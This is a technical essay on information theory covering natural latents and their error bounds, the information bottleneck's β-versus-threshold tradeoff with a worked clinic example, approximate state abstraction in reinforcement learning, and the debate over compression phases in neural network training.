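These constants matter because a constant latent always has a total error of I(X;Y), so the theorem guarantees nothing new unless the total stochastic error is less than I(X;Y)/C. Carol's batches share 3.9 bits, so at C = 96 that total would have to be below about 0.04 bits. The bias has a total error of 1 bit, which is too large. If the true constant is about 2, the theorem would guarantee a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 2 bits, while sixteen ranges achieve 1.3 bits.

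The theorem bounds the sum of the errors. One commenter objected that it would be better to fix the mediation error and bound only the redundancy error, but that version is false. Another commenter posted a counterexample from the language model Claude Opus 5, which uses a random bit X and a copy Y that is sometimes wrong. The stochastic latent equals X with a small probability λ and is otherwise blank. It reduces the mediation error slightly and has a redundancy error proportional to λ. A deterministic latent can't be blank at random, so matching even this small reduction requires a non-constant latent, whose redundancy error isn't scaled down by λ. If 10% of the copies are wrong and λ = 0.01, the redundancy errors are 0.005 bits for the stochastic latent and 0.469 bits for the deterministic one. The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because a constant latent has almost as small a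 sum of errors as the stochastic one.

A further Lean proof covers any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

### Tiny mixtures

The translation theorem allows errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that this assumption can't in general be relaxed to approximate agreement, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

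The counterexample is a channel that takes a million random bits as input X and gives a million bits as output Y. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies its input, but she assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the output being unrelated noise. Bob is almost certain that the output is noise and assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to it being a copy. The divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with a million bits.

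For Alice, X is an approximate natural latent because it mediates exactly and its redundancy error is a million bits times 2⁻⁵⁰, or about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is an approximate natural latent with a mediation error of the same size. Yet Alice's latent contains a million bits about the input, while Bob's contains none. Changing the length of the channel and the mixing probability can make the errors arbitrarily small and the gap between the latents arbitrarily large.

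Fifty bits is a large divergence, since Alice and Bob each consider the other almost certainly wrong. A small divergence in only one direction is no safer. Suppose Bob is certain that the channel is noise, and Alice gives a probability of one in a thousand that it copies its input. The divergence from Bob's distribution to Alice's is then 0.0014 bits, but Alice expects the input and output to share about 1,000 bits. The divergence in the other direction is also about 1,000 bits, because Bob has ruled out copying, which Alice considers possible.

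The post proposes three ways around the problem, including measuring closeness differently and defining natural latents relative to a single true distribution that both agents try to learn. It expresses reluctance about the first option, which would mean giving up a measure that fits so well with information theory and thermodynamics.

The remaining proposal requires latents that are robust to updating. One candidate is to resample each observable given the others and use the fresh copies as the latent. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's resampled latents differ by about a million bits in what they reveal about the input, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies. The authors later proved a general bound for this construction, but they call the bound mediocre. It includes a factor equal to the number of observables.

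A simpler latent also works for the channel. Let T equal X if the input and output match, and be blank otherwise. For both Alice and Bob, this latent's errors are less than 10⁻¹³ bits, about 20,000 times smaller than those of the latents in the counterexample. A strict enough threshold would therefore have rejected the two incompatible latents and kept one that both agents can use. A fixed ε causes trouble because it allows any latent with errors below it, including one that leaves out a possibility the other agent takes seriously.

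*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) shows how to detect such latents. If a latent has redundancy error ε under a mixture, its error under a component with weight α is at most ε/α. For Alice's X, dividing a billionth of a bit by 2⁻⁵⁰ gives a million bits, which is X's actual error if the channel is noise. If a latent also has a small error when the two hypotheses are equally likely, its error under either one is at most twice that error.

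Some readers of the tiny-mixtures post doubted that robustness was desirable. A short paper reporting one decisive experiment can change the concepts researchers use to divide up their subject, and it seems right that it should. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* regards tiny mixtures as the main remaining loophole in the argument for translation, but suggests that agents could settle such disagreements by experiment. With the channel, a single transmission would settle the matter, because two unrelated strings of a million random bits practically never match.

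## Choosing between the tradeoff curve and a fixed threshold

Suppose we want the smallest summary that loses at most ε bits of information about Y, so we minimise I(X;T) subject to I(X;Y|T) ≤ ε. The loss I(X;Y|T) equals I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), so the constraint requires I(T;Y) to be at least I(X;Y) − ε. The solution is the point on the tradeoff curve with the smallest I(X;T) that meets this requirement. A threshold combined with a preference for small summaries therefore selects one bottleneck solution.

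### The constraint and the multiplier

Every bottleneck solution solves a threshold problem. Let T minimise I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), and let ε be the amount of information about Y that T loses. If another summary lost no more than ε and had a smaller I(X;T), it would also have a lower objective, which is impossible because T minimises the objective.

The converse holds because the curve is concave. Given two summaries, one can toss a biased coin for each input to choose between them, and record the choice. The result lies on the straight line between the two original points, so the curve can't dip below that line. At each point of a concave curve, some straight line touches the curve without crossing it. If that line has slope 1/β, the point minimises the bottleneck objective at β.

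ε and β do not correspond one to one. At a sharp bend, many values of β give the same loss. In the clinic example, any β from 10 to 50 loses about 0.014 bits. On a straight segment, one β covers many values of ε, as happens when the target is a function of the input. Kolchinsky and colleagues note that people nearly always work with β because it avoids a non-linear constraint. To meet a given ε, one can solve the problem at several values of β and narrow the range until the loss matches ε. This search works because the loss never rises as β increases, but on a straight segment it must use one of the convex objectives instead.

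The match no longer holds for hard groupings, which rule out the coin toss. The clinic's high/low split loses 0.0144 bits, so it passes a threshold of 0.015 and fails one of 0.014. No other two-label grouping loses less, so the stricter threshold doubles the storage for each patient's label from one binary digit to two. The hard grouping with the least entropy that passes at 0.014 gives pattern 1 its own label, patterns 2 to 4 a second and patterns 5 to 8 a third. It has 1.41 bits of entropy and loses 0.012 bits. The deterministic bottleneck never selects it, because the high/low split scores better when β is below about 70 and the four pairs score better above that. With randomised summaries, the same change of threshold raises the smallest I(X;T) only from 0.995 to about 1.02 bits.

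### The objective as a sum of two errors

Natural latents have a mediation error and a redundancy error, and the bottleneck objective contains both. For any summary T computed from X, the mediation error is the loss, I(X;Y) − I(T;Y).

The stochastic form of redundancy has two errors, I(T;Y|X) and I(T;X|Y). The first is zero, because T depends on Y only through X. For the same reason, the information T carries about X and Y together is just I(X;T), and subtracting the part about Y leaves

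I(T;X|Y) = I(X;T) − I(T;Y).

Substituting both into the objective gives

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) = I(T;X|Y) + (β − 1) I(X;Y|T) − (β − 1) I(X;Y).

The last term is the same for every summary, so for β above 1 the bottleneck minimises the redundancy error plus (β − 1) times the mediation error. Someone who would accept four bits of redundancy error to remove one bit of mediation error should set β to 5, and someone who weighs the two equally should set it to 2.

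The algebra is not new. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed minimising I(X;T|Y) − γI(T;Y) and pointed out that this is the ordinary bottleneck with γ = β − 1. Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020), in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*, showed that the bottleneck has the same solutions as minimising

H(Y|T) + I(X;T|Y)/(β − 1).

Since H(Y|T) is the mediation error plus the constant H(Y|X), this is the expression above divided by β − 1. Both papers predate the work on natural latents, so the only step added here is to identify the two terms with the errors defined in that work. Kirsch and colleagues call I(X;T|Y) "redundant information" because it is superfluous for predicting Y. But for natural latents, redundancy means that both observables contain the latent, which is desirable, and I(X;T|Y) measures how far T falls short of it.

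We can redraw the tradeoff curve with the two errors as axes. Each summary is a point, and the best summaries form the lower-left boundary of the achievable points. A threshold for each error defines a rectangle with one corner at the origin, and a summary meets both thresholds exactly when its point lies inside. So an approximate natural latent computed from X exists exactly when the boundary enters the rectangle.

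Fischer preferred these axes because I(X;T|Y) is never negative, so its value is an upper limit on how much further a summary could shrink without predicting worse. On the usual axes, I(X;T) alone does not give this limit. But reaching zero without predicting worse may be impossible. In the clinic, a summary that keeps all the information about the disease has a redundancy error of at least 1.595 bits.

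### When the curve reaches the corner

Both errors are zero when I(X;T) and I(T;Y) each equal I(X;Y). On the usual axes, this point is the corner where the line of slope one from the origin reaches the curve's maximum height. For variables with finitely many values, an exact natural latent exists if and only if the tradeoff curve reaches this corner.

If the curve reaches the corner, the summary there has no mediation error and no redundancy error in the stochastic sense, so it is an exact stochastic natural latent. The joint table then splits into independent blocks, and the block label is a deterministic natural latent. Conversely, if an exact natural latent exists, the block label is a function of X, so it is one of the summaries the bottleneck optimizes over. It lies at the corner because both its errors are zero.

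Fischer calls the corner the Minimum Necessary Information point and treats it as the ideal for a learned representation. The measles example contradicts his claim that the largest possible ratio of I(T;Y) to I(X;T) equals one only when X determines Y. A representation can even reach the corner when X doesn't determine Y. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012), in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, consider X and Y that share a part Q and are otherwise independent. For example, two receipts from the same shop might show the shop's name above unrelated purchases. Neither receipt determines the other, yet both errors are zero when T is the shop's name.

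The curve reaches the corner only if it has slope one from the origin up to height I(X;Y). The clinic's curve has slope 1/2 at the origin, which is enough to rule out an exact natural latent.

### The clinic's summaries as natural latents

The earlier points on the clinic's curve convert directly into errors:

| Latent | Mediation error in bits | Redundancy error in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.405 | 0 |
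| Best summary at β = 2.5 | 0.158 | 0.294 |
| Best summary at β = 3 | 0.080 | 0.428 |
| Best summary at β = 5 | 0.020 | 0.584 |
| High/low split | 0.014 | 0.610 |
| Four pairs | 0 | 1.595 |
| The diagnosis itself | 0 | 0.595 |

The split is a good summary for predicting the disease but a poor natural latent. Its errors add up to 0.624 bits, compared with 0.405 for the constant, because most of the information it contains about a patient's symptoms cannot be inferred from the diagnosis.

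No other summary of the pattern comes close to being a natural latent either. The two errors on the boundary are equal when I(X;T) = I(X;Y), where each is about 0.215 bits. If both errors have the same threshold, a summary can therefore qualify only if that threshold is at least about 0.215 bits, which is more than half of the information the pattern and the disease share.

Fischer recommends γ = 1, or β = 2, as the natural setting. When the input determines the label, this setting reaches the corner, as any β above 1 does. In the clinic example, the best summary at β = 2 is a constant, which discards everything. Fischer also argues that any other weight makes the optimiser count the bits of I(T;Y) in two inconsistent ways. Because mutual information is symmetric, the two counts always agree when the probabilities are exact, so this argument can only apply to the approximations used in training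 neural networks.

The diagnosis, in the last row of the table, isn't on the curve because nobody can compute it from the symptoms. As a latent, though, both its errors are smaller than the split's. Natural latents treat X and Y alike, whereas the bottleneck summarises one to predict the other. Someone looking for a natural latent should therefore solve the bottleneck twice, once in each direction.

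### Latents that draw on both observables

Even solving it in both directions can miss the best latent. Suppose a valve is equally likely to be open or closed, and two gauges report its state, each independently wrong 5.3% of the time. The gauges disagree 10% of the time and share 0.531 bits of information.

The valve's true state has no mediation error and a stochastic redundancy error of 0.171 bits for each gauge, for a total of 0.34 bits. The best latent computed from one gauge has a total error of 0.41 bits. The bottleneck cannot find the valve's state, even with added randomness, because one gauge reading doesn't determine it.

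Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran studied latents of this general kind for a problem in cryptography, where two parties want to generate correlated random data without revealing more than necessary. For each pair X and Y, they define a **region of tension**, the set of achievable triples

(I(Y;T|X), I(X;T|Y), I(X;Y|T)),

along with all triples that are worse. T may depend on both observables. The first entry is zero exactly when T depends on Y only through X, so the bottleneck's boundary is the face of the region where that entry is zero. The bottleneck in the other direction gives the face where the second entry is zero.

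They prove that the region contains the origin exactly when an exact natural latent exists. They also find the smallest value on each axis when the other two errors are zero. In the clinic example, these values are 0.595, 1.595 and 0.405 bits. The second is H(G|Y), the uncertainty about the minimal sufficient statistic G once the diagnosis is known.

The region is convex, so one can find its boundary by minimising weighted sums of the three errors, much as β weights the two terms in the bottleneck objective. A latent needs at most |X||Y| + 2 values, which is 18 in the clinic example. *Bottlenecks CLUB* (Razeghi, Calmon and colleagues, 2022) cites an even larger region from information theory, whose extreme points include the bottleneck and two classical measures of common information.

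The conversion also uses the weaker, stochastic form of redundancy. The deterministic form adds the noise in the latent:

H(T|Y) = I(T;X|Y) + H(T|X).

The deterministic bottleneck penalizes this noise. Its objective H(T) − βI(T;Y) equals H(T|Y) plus (β − 1) times the mediation error, up to a constant. Kirsch and colleagues also give this version. Choosing one form over the other can reverse a ranking. The valve's state has a deterministic redundancy error of 0.298 bits for each gauge, or 0.60 bits in total, while a copy of the first gauge's reading has a total of only 0.47 bits.

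The two-error formula covers only two observables. For more, the forum post *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* suggests fixing the latent's entropy and maximising the sum of its mutual information with each observable. Low entropy favours redundancy and high entropy favours mediation, so entropy serves the same purpose as β. The post claims that an exact mediator always attains the largest sum for its entropy, but the valve is a counterexample. The valve's state and the first gauge's reading each have one bit of entropy and mediate exactly, yet their sums are 1.40 and 1.53 bits respectively. The argument is sound if the latent is a function of the observables, so anyone using the method should impose that condition.

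### Reasons to draw the curve

The curve shows how much relevant information each bit of summary adds, so nobody has to decide beforehand how much loss is acceptable. Most people who saw how little the clinic's second bit adds would stop at one, including many who could not have chosen a value for ε in advance.

The curve also shows whether the exact threshold matters. Among hard groupings, every ε from 0.015 to 0.15 gives the high/low split, so a hospital can choose any value in this range and get the same result. A hospital that picked 0.014 would store twice as many digits per patient for a negligible gain, and without the curve it would have no way of noticing.

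Sampling error makes a threshold near a bend particularly unreliable. With 1,000 patients, the estimated gain from the second bit has a standard error of 0.006 bits, six times the difference between thresholds of 0.014 and 0.015. The bend at one bit is still easy to see. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran prove a limit on how much slightly wrong probabilities can change the achievable errors, but it is too loose to help here. If the estimated table is off by 0.01 in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences), the limit allows each error to change by up to 0.19 bits.

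The effect of a threshold in bits also depends on how much information the symptoms carry about the disease. At ε = 0.02, the summary needs about one bit in the original clinic. When only 1% of patients have the disease, the symptoms carry just 0.018 bits about it, so even a constant summary meets the threshold. A fixed β has a similar problem. A threshold on the fraction of information lost transfers better between these two populations. The split loses 3.6% of the available information in the first and 6% in the second, so a 10% limit would accept it in both.

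### Reasons to fix a threshold

Sometimes the limit is set externally, as when a storage format allows only four labels or a law caps how much a released record reveals about a sensitive attribute. Razeghi and colleagues study the second case by adding a limit on leaked information to the usual tradeoff between size and usefulness. If the cap is binding, the data owner's preferred exchange rate between privacy and usefulness is irrelevant.

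Thresholds are also easier to reason with. Suppose a nurse summarises the symptoms as a code, and an administrator then summarises the code. The information lost in the two steps adds up exactly, so if each step loses at most 0.01 bits, the total is at most 0.02. In the theorems about natural latents, errors likewise add from one step of a proof to the next.

There is no comparable rule for β. The general bound from the limit argument guarantees only that the clinic's loss at β = 10 is at most 0.2 bits, about fourteen times the true figure. But solving the problem at β = 10 gives the actual loss, 0.014 bits, which can be used in any proof that accepts a threshold. These proofs depend only on the size of the errors, so the limit doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

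When the result is meant to be a test, the threshold ε should be fixed in advance so that the claim can fail. Otherwise, a researcher who claims that some variable is an approximate natural latent can always call its errors small after seeing them. The tradeoff curve is less suited to testing, because people can reasonably disagree about where a smooth curve bends.

A bound in bits can also be converted into a bound on prediction error, which is easier to judge. By Pinsker's inequality, if a summary loses at most ε bits about a yes-or-no target, the predicted probability is off by at most √(0.347ε) on average. For the high/low split, this bound is 7.1 percentage points, and the actual average error is 5. Someone who can tolerate an average error of 5 points can set the threshold at 0.0072 bits.

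### Rare inputs with large errors

That guarantee limits only the average loss, so a summary can meet it and still be badly wrong about a few people. Suppose one person in 10,000 at a screening programme has a pattern that means a 99% chance of disease, and everyone else has a 1% chance. Giving everybody the same label loses only 0.0006 bits, because the affected group is so small. The summary passes at ε = 0.001, even though it puts the affected group's risk at about 1% instead of 99%.

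The bottleneck objective averages over people in the same way. Giving the rare pattern its own label beats giving everyone the same label only if β is above about 2.3. If the rare pattern meant a 20% chance of disease instead of 99%, β would have to be above about 24, even though these people would still have twenty times the usual risk.

Limiting the divergence D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)) separately for every input and every label it can receive is better than reducing ε or increasing β, which is unreliable because a still rarer pattern can always go undetected. The clinic's split satisfies a limit of 0.017 bits, as its largest divergence is 0.016 bits. In the screening programme, the limit would force a separate label however rare the pattern was. However, rare inputs of no practical importance can force extra labels too.

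### State abstraction in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward over time, has a well-developed theory of such worst-case thresholds. The agent's situation at any moment is its state, and real problems often have too many states to treat separately. State abstraction merges states that are alike for the purposes of the task.

Exact abstraction has the same weakness as the minimal sufficient statistic, since in many environments no two states are exactly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017, revised from a 2016 conference paper), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore allow states to be merged when they are nearly alike. In one of their four versions, two states may share a group only if their Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total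 reward the agent can expect from taking that action and then behaving optimally, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for a discount factor γ below 1.

The agent then finds the best plan for the merged problem and follows it in the original one. Abel and colleagues prove that, whatever state it starts in, it loses at most

2ε/(1 − γ)²

compared with optimal behaviour. Their argument has three steps:

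1. Merging introduces an error of up to ε at each step, so the Q-values in the merged problem are off by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ).
2. The action that looks best in the merged problem may be overrated by this amount and the truly best action underrated by as much, so the choice costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
3. The agent may make such a choice at every step, and adding up the discounted costs gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

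With rewards between 0 and 1, no plan can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2. At γ = 0.9, ε = 0.001 guarantees a loss of at most 0.2 out of a possible 10, while ε = 0.05 guarantees nothing. The threshold must be stricter when the agent has to plan further ahead. At γ = 0.99, even ε = 0.005 guarantees nothing.

Optimal Q-values are usually unavailable until someone has solved the problem. Another version of the method merges states with similar rewards and similar probabilities of moving to each next state. Both are known from the problem's description. This version's guarantee is much weaker. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, its bound for a given ε is about 900 times as large.

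These guarantees do not depend on how often the agent visits a state, so they hold for rare states as well as common ones. Like thresholds on information, they have the drawback that the best grouping may not be unique. If three states have Q-values of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 for their only action and ε is 0.01, the middle state can join either neighbour, but all three cannot merge.

Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes the threshold ε as a way to tune how aggressively the method merges states. Abel and colleagues had already varied ε in simulated tasks, comparing the degree of compression with the loss in performance. Varying ε produces a tradeoff curve, and each point on it comes with a guarantee for every state. In 2019, Abel and other co-authors treated state abstraction as a compression tradeoff from the outset. The threshold theory bounds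 how badly a given abstraction can perform, but a designer still has to compare several abstractions to choose how much to compress.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Decide what the summary is for. To predict Y from X, compare the size of the summary with its mediation error. To find a concept that X and Y share, compute the redundancy error as well, and solve the bottleneck in both directions.
2. Check whether Y is a function of X. If it is, the curve is already known, and any β above 1 returns Y itself.
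3. If a proof, a law or a storage format sets a limit, convert it to bits and find the smallest summary that meets it. For hard groupings, search the groupings directly, because a sweep over β can miss the best one.
4. If nothing sets a limit, draw the curve on held-out data and stop where the next bit adds too little to be worth storing, or less than the sampling error.
5. Find the input with the largest divergence between its own prediction and its label's. If a mistake of that size would be unacceptable even once, set a limit for each input and repeat the search.
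6. Report I(X;T), I(T;Y) and I(X;Y) along with any β or ε, so that readers can calculate both errors and apply a threshold of their own.

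## Testing whether training has a compression phase

Each layer of a neural network computes a summary of the input, so one can plot it next to the tradeoff curve like any of the clinic's summaries. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did this throughout training and reported that layers first gain information about the target, then spend most of training losing information about the input. Other researchers found the second phase in some networks and not in others. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measured I(X;T), whose exact value could not have fallen in the original networks.

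### From a layer to a point

A network consists of layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by an adjustable weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed **activation function** to the sum. The two activation functions that matter most here are tanh and ReLU. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. A tanh neuron is **saturated** when its sum is so far from zero that its output is almost exactly −1 or 1. ReLU turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, so it has no upper limit. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the prediction error. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

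The outputs of a layer's neurons for a given input are its activations, and together they make up T. In the original experiments, tracing a layer on the information plane took four steps:

1. Pause training at some epoch and run every input through the network.
2. Sort each neuron's activation into one of several equal bins. Inputs that land in the same bin for every neuron count as having the same summary.
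3. Compute I(X;T) and I(T;Y) from the resulting table and plot the point.
4. Resume training and repeat, so that the points form a path.

A layer that moves left is compressing its input, and one that moves up is gaining information about the target. Each layer depends on the input only through the layer before it, so by the data-processing inequality neither coordinate can increase from one layer to the next. In a network without noise, T is a function of X, so I(X;T) equals H(T).

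### Two phases in a small tanh network

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used a task with few enough possible inputs to list them all. Each input was one of 4,096 equally likely strings of 12 binary digits, so H(X) was 12 bits, and a slightly noisy rule gave each string a yes-or-no label. The networks had up to seven layers, which narrowed from 12 neurons to 2 and used tanh everywhere except at the output. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks with different starting weights and training samples, and sorted the activations into 30 bins between −1 and 1.

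When the networks were trained on 85% of the strings, I(T;Y) rose for a few hundred epochs. I(X;T) then fell slowly until training ended at around 10,000 epochs. The 50 networks followed similar paths and finished near one another, close to the tradeoff curve. The 12-neuron layer, however, kept nearly all the information about the input.

The training objective does not reward compression, so the second phase needed an explanation. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked for one in stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. At each step, it uses a small random batch of examples to estimate the gradient, the best change to the weights. Until about epoch 350, the average gradient was much larger than its variation between batches. After that, the variation dominated, and at about the same time the layers began moving left on the information plane.

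They argued that the weights then move randomly among settings with low training error, spreading as widely as the error allows. In their view, this also minimises I(X;T), so the layers lose information about X that the prediction does not need.

The last step does not follow, because I(X;T) describes one network with fixed weights. Random wandering during training makes it hard to predict what those weights will be, but the resulting network can still distinguish every input.

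There was also little evidence that the phases were general. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found them again with a second artificial rule. On MNIST, they checked only that the gradients became noisy, and argued that this was enough for compression to occur. They did say that the result needed verifying on larger problems. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Shwartz-Ziv's 2021 doctoral thesis, still presents the two phases as a result about stochastic gradient descent.

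### Networks that did not compress

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, repeated the experiment with ReLU in place of tanh, and the compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe the result, I(X;T) seemed to rise throughout training in every ReLU layer. Only the final layer, which used a sigmoid (an S-shaped function like tanh), compressed. Networks trained on MNIST showed the same contrast, as did a comparison of soft-sign, which saturates at both ends, with soft-plus, which saturates at one. Linear networks, which have no activation function, did not compress either.

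Saxe and colleagues concluded that saturation caused the compression. As training makes the weights larger, more tanh neurons reach the flat ends of the curve. Different inputs then give activations close to −1 or 1, which fall into the outermost bins, and H(T) drops.

Two observations count against the explanation that gradient noise causes compression. ReLU networks trained by the same noisy method usually showed no compression, and *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) also reports this objection. Tanh networks still compressed much as before under full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step and so has no noise from sampling batches.

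The original authors replied while the paper was still under public review, as Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount in *Information Bottleneck*. They wrote that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no second phase. Noshad and colleagues then applied their own estimator to the ReLU counterexample and reported both phases in 2019, so changing the estimator was enough to reverse the result.

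Other ReLU results were also mixed. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used bins that adjust to the activations. Some ReLU networks compressed and others did not, and in some, compression came before fitting. The average over 50 networks showed no distinct phases, so an average can hide compression in individual runs. Three other activation functions that do not saturate at both ends (ELU, Swish and a centred version of soft-plus) also produced compression, though less than tanh. Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that ReLU networks can compress when the input contains information irrelevant to the task.

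Saxe and colleagues were therefore right that networks can learn without a visible compression phase, and later work has confirmed it. But their explanation was too narrow, because an activation function that saturates at both ends is only one of several causes of compression.

Lorenzen and colleagues, drawing on a review by Bernhard Geiger, sorted 21 studies by result. Six observed a compression phase, six did not, and nine had mixed findings. Shwartz-Ziv himself wrote one of the six negative studies with Alexander Alemi, and it forms a chapter of his thesis. It covers infinitely wide networks, for which many information measures have exact formulas. Counting results cannot settle the question because the studies used the same name for different quantities.

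### Why the exact value cannot fall

Suppose a single tanh neuron responds to a continuous input, such as a temperature. Its activation is a real number that depends only on the temperature. Sorting the activation into bins gives a finite entropy, but once the bins are narrow, each halving of their width adds about one bit, without limit. The exact I(X;T) is therefore infinite. Amjad and Geiger (2019), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, showed that this problem is general to deterministic networks with the standard activation functions, including ReLU.

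If the input has finitely many values, as in the original experiment, I(X;T) is finite but constant. Tanh is strictly increasing, so different sums always give different activations. Two input strings could share all their activations in a layer only through an exact coincidence among the weights, and with random starting weights the probability of that is zero. Every tanh layer therefore identifies the string, even a layer with two neurons, and I(X;T) is 12 bits at every epoch. (ReLU can lose some information, because it maps all negative sums to zero.)

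*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed this for the original network. As the bins narrowed, the curves of binned information rose towards 12 bits and flattened out. The fall seen in 2017 was in the entropy of the binned activations.

The fitting phase has the same problem. A layer that identifies the input string also contains all of the string's information about the label, so even an untrained tanh layer is a sufficient statistic. Training therefore did not add this information, and the rise in I(T;Y) during the first few hundred epochs shows only that the label became readable from coarse activations.

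*A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) calls the bottleneck an ill-posed problem for such networks. It also mentions architectures in which every layer is invertible by design. These networks cannot compress in the information-theoretic sense, however they are trained.

### One neuron and two bin widths

A single neuron from Goldfeld and colleagues shows how the bin width can create or remove a compression phase. The input x is −3, −1, 1 or 3, each equally likely, so H(X) is 2 bits. The first three values belong to one class and the value 3 belongs to the other. The neuron outputs tanh(wx + b). Training settles on a bias of about −2.3w, and the weight w grows from zero. We can compute the activations at a few weights, then sort them into 20 bins of width 0.1 or two bins of width 1:

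| Weight w | Activations for x = −3, −1, 1, 3 | Exact I(X;T) in bits | Bins of width 0.1 | Bins of width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.485, −0.319, −0.129, 0.070 | 2 | 2 | 0.811 |
| 0.5 | −0.990, −0.929, −0.572, 0.336 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.811 |
| 2 | −1.000, −1.000, −0.989, 0.885 | 2 | 0.811 | 0.811 |

With narrow bins, the neuron seems to go through both phases. The four activations first spread into four bins, which gives 2 bits. As the weight grows, the activations for −3 and −1 fall into the lowest bin, followed later by the activation for 1. With wide bins, the information rises to 0.811 bits and stays there. The exact information is 2 bits at every weight above zero, because even in the last row, the activations still differ in later decimal places.

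By the end, the narrow bins separate only the two classes, and 0.811 bits is the entropy of the class label. The binned activation has become a minimal sufficient statistic for the class, which is why the original plots looked so much like the information bottleneck. But when this happens depends on the bin width. With bins of width 0.001, the value at w = 2 is still 1.5 bits, and the last merger happens only when w passes about 2.9.

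ReLU causes a different problem because its activations have no upper limit. Suppose four inputs give activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With bins of width 1, they share a bin and the binned information is zero. If the weights grow tenfold, the activations become 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the binned information rises to 2 bits, although only the scale of the activations has changed.

In their ReLU experiment, Saxe and colleagues used 100 bins and set the upper limit at the largest activation from any epoch. If activations grow during training, those from early epochs occupy only the lowest bins. Growing weights may therefore account for some of the rise in I(X;T) that they reported, and could also have hidden compression, so their finding of no compression needed to be checked with another method.

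### Networks with built-in noise

Goldfeld and colleagues made I(X;T) meaningful by adding independent Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron, during both training and use. When two activations differ by less than the typical size of the noise, neither the next layer nor the researcher can easily tell them apart. With this noise, I(X;T) is finite and can change with the weights.

They first checked that noisy networks resemble ordinary ones. On MNIST, a network without noise made about 50 errors on the validation images. Networks with noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.1 made 50 or 51 errors, but the count rose to 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5. Small amounts of noise also left the internal activations similar to those of the noiseless network.

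In the single neuron with noise of standard deviation 0.01, the activations for −3 and −1 are six standard deviations apart at w = 0.5, so they are easy to distinguish. At w = 1 they are only about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. When Goldfeld and colleagues trained the neuron, I(X;T) rose and then dipped at around epochs 1,000 and 10,000, as the second and then the third activation merged with the first.

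They used ordinary gradient descent on the four inputs, so the growth of the weight was enough to cause the fall without random batches. Armano (2025), in *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons*, rightly describes the two-phase claim as still disputed, but credits Goldfeld and colleagues with suggesting that compression may result from the stochastic search. Goldfeld and colleagues attributed compression to clustering, in which inputs of the same class come to have nearly the same activations.

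They then tested this explanation on several versions of the network from the 2017 experiment:

- **Tanh with noise of 0.005.** In the fifth layer, I(X;T) rose until epoch 28. The activations began to cluster at around epoch 80 and I(X;T) fell, then fell further as saturation pushed the clusters into opposite corners.
- **Tanh with a penalty that keeps the weights under control.** Most neurons did not saturate, no tight clusters formed, and the compression disappeared apart from small early fluctuations.
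- **Linear activations.** Clusters formed anyway as the layers projected the inputs into fewer dimensions, and I(X;T) fell without any saturation.
- **ReLU.** I(X;T) stayed roughly constant. Negative sums gathered at zero while positive activations kept spreading out, and the two effects nearly cancelled.

In a separate example with two neurons, they used leaky ReLU, which never saturates because it shrinks negative sums to a tenth of their size instead of setting them to zero. The inputs of one class still drew together, and I(X;T) fell. These results support clustering as the general cause of compression, with saturation as one way to produce it. By contrast, *Learning in PINNs* (2024), which studies networks that learn to solve physical equations, suggests that compression there is mainly saturation of the activations and need not involve a dramatic loss of information.

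The amount of noise affects the result, as the bin width did. When Goldfeld and colleagues doubled the noise in the tanh network to 0.01, the neurons still saturated and the activations still clustered, but I(X;T) hardly fell, because the noise had already blurred the differences within each class and left little information to lose. Unlike the bins, the noise is part of the network, so the measured value is a true property of a working system. However, it describes only the network with that amount of noise and does not apply to a noiseless one.

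For larger networks, the information plane becomes uninformative even with very coarse bins. Goldfeld and colleagues gave each neuron of their noiseless MNIST network two bins, one for negative and one for positive activations. The binned information stayed at about 13.3 bits, the maximum for 10,000 images, in every layer and at every epoch. A layer with 128 neurons has 2¹²⁸ combinations of bins, so two images almost never share the same combination.

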